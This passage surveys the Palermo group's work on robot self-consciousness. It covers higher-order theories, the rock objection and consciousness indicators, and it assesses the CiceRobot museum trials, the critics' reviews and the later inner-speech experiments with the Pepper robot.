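Rosenthal accepts the surprising answer that the experience is of green. On his view, consciousness is a matter of how a person's mental life appears to that person, and a thought with no target produces the same appearance as a thought with one. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, uses the term "non-relational" for models on which the higher-order state determines what the experience is like. Other theorists propose what Brown calls joint-determination models, which make the higher-order and first-order contents parts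 of the same mental state. This rules out a higher-order content without a first-order one, though the two might still not match, and Brown distinguishes versions of the model by how they handle misrepresentation.

On a non-relational theory, a technician could give the robot an experience of an armchair by editing a file, provided the robot met the theory's other conditions, but the edit would not produce an experience on a joint-determination theory. Even a record of a real perception might not be enough on that theory, because a copy made a second later in a separate store is not part of the perception it describes.

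### The problem of the rock

In 1993 the philosopher Alvin Goldman raised a more basic objection, which applies even if the record is accurate and timely. A rock does not become conscious when someone thinks about it, so why should a mental state? The question is pressing for the Palermo architecture because it uses points to represent both objects and the robot's perceptions of them. Nobody supposes that an armchair becomes conscious because a set of points represents it, and it is not obvious why the robot's perception of the armchair should become conscious because a further point represents it.

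Lycan replies that the theory is only about mental states. To call a mental state conscious is to say that its subject is aware of being in it, and a rock is not a state that anyone can be in. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) likewise starts from the commonsense idea that we are aware of ourselves as being in our conscious states. On this view, for a perception to be conscious is for its subject to be aware of it, and this awareness does not change the perception itself. Rocco Gennaro, who favours a joint-determination model, instead answers that the higher-order and first-order parts have to combine into one complex state, and that a rock outside the head cannot be part of such a state.

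Lycan's reply explains why we don't call rocks conscious, but someone can accept it and still ask why a state should feel like anything because its subject is aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* says the deeply controversial issue is whether any functional notion can explain phenomenal consciousness. Higher-order theorists think one can, but a reader who doubts it will find that the replies don't weaken the rock objection.

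Manzotti and Chella (2018) later raised a similar question in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, arguing that researchers keep choosing some intermediate level, such as integrated information or a global workspace, without explaining why it should produce consciousness. The same objection applies to second-order points if someone offers them as an explanation of experience, but not if they are offered as an account of self-consciousness in the 2008 paper's sense, which leaves experience out.

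### Indicators of consciousness

Researchers can also assess an AI system without first settling these disputes by looking for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took this approach in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and developed it in a journal article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). They worked on the assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Four of the 14 indicators in the 2023 work come from higher-order theories, especially perceptual reality monitoring. On that theory, a perception is conscious when a further mechanism classifies it as a reliable picture of the present world rather than as imagination or noise.

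Butlin, Long and colleagues did not assess the Palermo architecture, but its published features allow a rough comparison.

| Higher-order indicator | Nearest feature of the Palermo design | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Perception that is generative, top-down or noisy | The robot generates the image it expects and compares it with the camera's | Good |
| Monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptions from noise | An error score for each expected image, and a mark for "perceived" or "imagined" | Partial |
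| A general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, with a strong tendency to update beliefs in line with the monitoring | Logical statements and plans, and corrections to the robot's estimated position | Partial |
| Sparse and smooth coding that generates a "quality space" | A conceptual space in which distance measures dissimilarity | Good on smoothness, unclear on sparseness |

The error score comes from the matching process that Chella and Gaglio described in 2009. CiceRobot generates many possible positions for itself, draws the view from each and compares the vertical edges with those in the camera image. It keeps the positions that fit best. This is a kind of monitoring that changes the robot's estimate of its position, but it is much narrower than a general ability to judge which perceptions to trust. The mark for "perceived" or "imagined" stores the result of such a judgement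 but doesn't give the robot a way to make it.

Second-order points do not appear in the table. They record that the robot perceived, say, an armchair, whereas the second indicator concerns whether the robot can tell a good perception from a bad one. A robot could keep perfect records of its perceptions and still trust them all equally. A designer could bring second-order points closer to meeting the indicator by storing the error score in each one. The robot could then report that it thought it saw an armchair but that the match was poor, and look again.

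## Robot tests and the response of other researchers

CiceRobot gave guided tours of the archaeological museum in Agrigento, in southern Sicily, during two test periods. The Palermo group ran the first from January to June 2005 and the second, with a new version of the architecture, from March to July 2006. The robot was an RWI B21, a wheeled research machine with sonar, a laser rangefinder and a camera that could pan and tilt.

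### What the robot reported in 2005

In one trial reported in AISB's 2005 proceedings, a user with a handheld computer asked the robot to find a photo of a museum object and then come to the user, whose GPS position the computer sent. While the robot planned, its linguistic area produced statements that it had received an order, had made a plan, was imagining carrying it out, had met a difficulty and was refining the plan. When people were standing at its destination, the robot imagined itself repeatedly trying to get in. It then looked for another place with a copy of the same object.

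These statements concern the robot's own planning, so they are more relevant to self-consciousness in the 2008 sense than any measure of how well it drove. But the robot produced them as it went along, like progress messages, and Chella, Frixione and Gaglio reported no test of whether it could answer questions about them later. They wrote only that the robot "may" remember its whole sequence of actions through higher-order knoxels, and may then learn to repeat the successful ones and avoid the dangerous ones.

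### Expected and actual images

The 2006 version added a check on what the robot saw. Chella and Macaluso (2007) explained in *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment* that the controller sends each motor command to the wheels and a copy to a 3D simulator, which contains a model of the museum and the robot. The simulator moves the simulated robot and draws the view the robot should now have. A comparator measures the mismatch between this image and the real camera's image, and the simulator uses the result to correct the simulated robot's position. The controller then uses 3D information about the surroundings from the simulator to adjust its plans.

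The comparator uses long vertical edges, such as the sides of columns and doorways, and the relative positions of their midpoints. In an invented example, the camera image has three edges, with gaps of 80 and 120 pixels between them. The simulator predicts gaps of 81 and 118 pixels from one position, and 140 and 140 from another. The first prediction is off by 3 pixels in total and the second by 80, so the robot is much more likely to be in the first position.

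CiceRobot makes this comparison for many possible positions at once, using an algorithm called a particle filter. When the robot moves, the filter shifts the best-matching positions accordingly, generates new ones around them and compares again, until they converge on a single moving point. Repeating the comparison helps in a hall with evenly spaced columns, where two positions may give almost the same view, because the views will usually differ a few metres further on.

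For comparison, Chella and Macaluso ran the robot with a purely reactive controller and odometry, which estimates position from the turning of the wheels. Odometry cannot detect its own errors, and they add up. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree will be about 35 centimetres off course after 20 metres. In the museum, the two versions followed nearly the same path at first and then separated. They came close again when both turned right to follow the corridor back to base, then separated once more.

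Chella and Macaluso concluded that the robot with the simulator operated "more precisely and in a more satisfactory way". That is probably true, given how odometry drifts, but their graph plots the distance between the two paths, not the distance of either from the correct path. They did not report an average error or the number of repeated tours. The temporary agreement in the corridor does not mean that the odometry had recovered, since two diverging paths can cross by accident.

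The comparison provides very little evidence about self-consciousness. The better robot had a model of its own body in the museum, which helped it to know where it was. Neither robot used second-order points, so the result doesn't show whether those points help. The robots also differed in that only one corrected its position by sight. Museum robots had used probabilistic methods of this general kind before. Wolfram Burgard, Sebastian Thrun and colleagues described one such robot in 1999, in a paper that Chella and Macaluso cite, and did not present it as conscious.

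Chella and Gaglio wrote in 2009 that a robot with "artificial phenomenology" performs complex tasks better than an "unconscious" reactive robot. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that a robot navigates better if it checks its position against a camera image.

An experimenter could test the 2008 proposal by moving an armchair after the robot has passed it, letting the robot see it in its new place, and then asking where the robot first saw it. A robot with only an up-to-date map would give the new place, while one with second-order points should give the old place and explain that the armchair has since moved. The trial would also need a third robot with an ordinary time-stamped log, because a log could supply the same answer. Second-order points would have to do something the log could not, or do the same thing with fewer resources.

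Chella, Liotta and Macaluso (2007) reported in *CiceRobot* that the robot could adapt a tour to visitors' preferences, and considered it a fully functional museum guide. This is a practical success, but adapting a tour requires the robot to represent what visitors want rather than what it has perceived.

### The botanical garden

The group's next robot guide worked in the University of Palermo's botanical garden. Chella, Macaluso and colleagues (2007) presented its early stages in *RoBotanic*. Chella also used the robot to implement and test an architecture based on higher-order perception, with the same distinction between the robot's outer and inner worlds as in the 2008 paper, so this was the most direct trial of the proposal. However, Chella's summary of the work gives no measurements, so it doesn't show whether the higher-order perceptions affected the robot's behaviour.

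Barone, Macaluso and colleagues, in *A Brain Inspired Architecture for an Outdoor Robot Guide*, described a different architecture for the same project. Their robot divided its resources among its activities according to an emotional model of attention and effort. They also had it dramatise its work, following theories of drama, so that visitors would perceive it as a social agent.

Barone and colleagues found the garden difficult for a robot, with crowds, large distances and noisy sensor readings. These conditions would make a good test of higher-order perception, because a record of how things seemed at the time is more useful to a robot that often mistakes one thing for another. The robot can use the record to work out later which of its beliefs came from a bad view.

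### A "conscious perception loop"

The best-documented criticism of the group's work from this period is in *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008), a review of the fifteen papers in a 2007 collection that Chella edited with Manzotti. Nine researchers contributed, but each paper had a single unnamed reviewer, with whom the others did not necessarily agree. The review did not cover the 2008 article or second-order points, but it did cover a chapter by Chella and another by Gaglio.

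Chella had argued that a new generation of robots, able to act in unfamiliar, unstructured surroundings, should attend to what is relevant, choose their own goals and decide how to reach them, and that such robots "must show some form of artificial consciousness". The reviewer replied that Lego robots in first-year university courses already met this description. Students program them to find their way through new versions of Wumpus World, a simple cave game from AI textbooks, and nobody thinks they are conscious. The reviewer also studied the diagram of the "conscious perception loop" that Chella attributed to CiceRobot, and found an ordinary flow of data that deserved only the name "perception loop". The engineering seemed competent, but describing it in loaded philosophical terms did not give the robot the properties those terms stand for.

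The Lego comparison is a little unfair, since CiceRobot had the harder task of finding its way round a real building full of people. But Chella needed to explain why the harder task requires consciousness, and the matching process does not explain this, because an engineer can describe all of it without using the word. The title of Chella and Macaluso's (2009) article on the same process, *The Perception Loop in CiceRobot, a Museum Guide Robot*, does not mention consciousness.

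Another chapter in the book described a similar design and received a more favourable review. Owen Holland, Rob Knight and Richard Newcombe had built CRONOS, a robot modelled on human anatomy, and SIMNOS, a simulation of the robot and its surroundings. They too thought that consciousness might arise from an agent's model of itself interacting with its model of the world, but they did not claim that CRONOS was conscious. The reviewer did not expect the work to convince sceptics but called the approach novel and thought-provoking. Different reviewers may have assessed the two chapters, so the contrast is weak evidence, but it suggests that the problem with CiceRobot was how Chella described it.

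Gaglio's chapter was mostly a history of artificial intelligence, organised around the question of how meaning gets into a machine. The reviewer thought the most interesting part might be the discussion of conceptual spaces, in which Gaglio argued that a robot's symbols can get their meaning from within the system, without an observer. The chapter ended with a section on the robot's self, in which Gaglio suggested that consciousness arises when a sequence of distinctions between representations collapses, step by step. The reviewer regretted that this was the shortest part and wanted to know what the collapses were and how the self was involved.

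In 2009 Chella and Gaglio used "collapse" again, this time for the moment when the matching process settles on one perceived situation out of the many that the conceptual space could generate. If Gaglio meant something similar in 2007, that answers the reviewer's first question. The second question is still unanswered, because a robot can settle on one view of an armchair without representing itself as the one who sees it.

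In the 2009 paper, Chella and Gaglio said that they meant "artificial qualia" metaphorically and were not claiming real experience. If we accept this disclaimer, the reviewer's complaint about loaded terms doesn't apply to the phrase, since a metaphor can't be false in the way a claim can. But later in the same paper they described the process of reconstructing the scene as "altogether conscious to the robot" and said that it accounts for conscious perceptual experience. A reader could fairly take these statements literally, and they are open to the same objection as the 2007 chapter.

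### Citations and other approaches

In January 2026 the University of Palermo's repository listed 70 citations of the 2008 article by Chella and colleagues in Scopus, about four a year, and 45 in Web of Science, which covers a different set of journals. These totals don't separate papers that built on the model from those that mentioned it in passing, and they may include the authors' own later work.

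According to the survey in *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* by Chella, Pipitone and colleagues (2020), Novianto and Williams complained that some robot systems had aspects of self-awareness but ignored the role of attention and used too many resources. They proposed ASMO, a system in which an attention mechanism settles the competition between processes. The complaint about attention does not fit Chella, Frixione and Gaglio's architecture, where a focus of attention scans the conceptual space, but the complaint about resources resembles their own concession about the model's computational demands.

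Selmer Bringsjord, one of the nine reviewers, approached self-consciousness through logic. In 2015 he and his colleagues wrote a set of axioms for it and programmed NAO humanoid robots to take a test adapted from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The experimenter tells three robots that some of them have received a "dumbing pill", which stops them from speaking, and asks each one which pill it received. The robot that can still speak says it does not know. It then hears its own voice and works out that it did not get the dumbing pill.

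This test has a clear criterion for passing, which the trials of CiceRobot lacked. But a robot could pass it without any second-order points, because it only has to recognise its own voice and draw a conclusion. Bringsjord co-edited a 2019 collection on consciousness in humanoid robots with Chella and others.

### Chella's later doubts

Chella came to doubt the kind of explanation that the group's earlier papers had offered. In 2018, he and Manzotti criticised the "intermediate level fallacy", in which a theorist chooses an intermediate level without explaining why, and also weakens the notion of consciousness until it resembles that level. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a central system makes it available to the rest of the mind, so access to information takes the place of experience.

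They did not mention the 2008 architecture, but their argument applies to what the group had written about it elsewhere. In 2005 Chella, Frixione and Gaglio described the conceptual area, where they located the robot's awareness, as a workspace in agreement with global workspace theory. In 2009 Chella and Gaglio supported their account of the robot's "phenomenal experience" by comparing the robot, which represents whole armchairs, to a person who sees only the front of an armchair but takes in its whole shape. But a computer-aided design program also represents whole armchairs, so the analogy doesn't explain why there should be any experience.

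The 2008 definition avoids this criticism by leaving out experience, but Manzotti and Chella would hardly have considered that progress. They called it a "delusion" to think that researchers could work on the functions of consciousness and leave experience to a future breakthrough.

Their own proposal was that experience is outside the agent. When someone looks at a banana, the experience is the banana itself, because the banana is yellow, long and slightly bent, and nothing in the brain is. They said that dreams and hallucinations consist of objects that affected the body in the past and are still having effects, but admitted that this needed much more discussion. The obvious difficulty is that a dream can contain things the dreamer has never met, so on this theory they must be made of pieces of things the dreamer has met.

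If this is right, the idea of higher-order perception needs rethinking. A robot that recalls an armchair would be perceiving the armchair again after a delay, rather than perceiving an inner world that contains its earlier perception. The record could still be useful for answering visitors' questions, but it would no longer give access to the robot's mind.

*From Modeling to Implementing the Perception Loop in Self-Conscious Systems* (2010) had already used an externalist view of this general kind to develop a design process for self-conscious robots. Enactivists, who hold that perception consists in a living body's active interaction with its surroundings, were among those accused of the fallacy in 2018. Scarinzi (2020) defended them against this charge in *Enactively Conscious Robots*.

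### Robots that talk to themselves

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio also continued to work on conceptual spaces. In 2013, Gaglio and colleagues, including Agnese Augello, published an algebra for manipulating these spaces. In 2017, Chella and Frixione, with Antonio Lieto, recommended conceptual spaces as a common language between the levels of a cognitive architecture. Neither project depends on the robot being self-conscious.

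Chella's work on self-awareness moved towards language. In 2020 he and his colleagues gave a Pepper humanoid robot a form of inner speech. They argued that people use inner speech to notice and label their own states. Someone who says "I feel sad" is describing the sadness as well as feeling it, which puts some distance between the person and the feeling. The team, which included the psychologists Alain Morin and Famira Racy, pointed to evidence that people who lose inner speech through brain injury also lose some self-awareness.

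In their example, the robot looks at a table of fruit and cutlery. Its vision system recognises an apple and sends the word "apple" to a store that works like an inner ear. The robot looks the word up in its memory, produces the phrase "apple is a fruit" and feeds the phrase back into the store as if it had heard it. That phrase leads to "orange is a fruit", so the robot searches the table for an orange and finds one. It can do this silently or aloud. Its expectations come partly from stored facts and partly from learned associations, as they did in the group's 1997 vision system.

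Chella and colleagues mention the 2008 article when they describe how the robot watches itself. As Pepper reaches for the apple, it uses its camera and the motion sensors in its arm to recognise that the moving arm is its own. It then produces phrases such as "my arm is moving" and "I grasp apple". Chella and colleagues called this a simple form of self-awareness. It falls short of the 2008 definition because the phrases describe the robot's arm, not its perception. "I see an apple" or "I thought it was a pear" would come closer. The loop itself is closer to higher-order perception, since the robot takes in what it has just produced.

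Speaking aloud is useful because it lets people nearby follow the robot's reasoning and decide how far to trust it. But it is weak evidence of self-awareness. The designers had hand-coded the rule that led from apples to oranges, and a programmer can just as easily make a robot say "I".

In 2021 Pipitone and Chella tested the effect of inner speech by asking Pepper to help lay a table according to rules of etiquette. They sometimes gave it an instruction that broke the rules, such as putting a napkin in the wrong place. With inner speech, Pepper talked through the conflict before acting, and it completed more of the tasks than it did without inner speech. Unlike the museum trial, this experiment compared the robot with and without the ability the researchers were studying. However, Pepper could talk through a problem without remembering anything it had seen.
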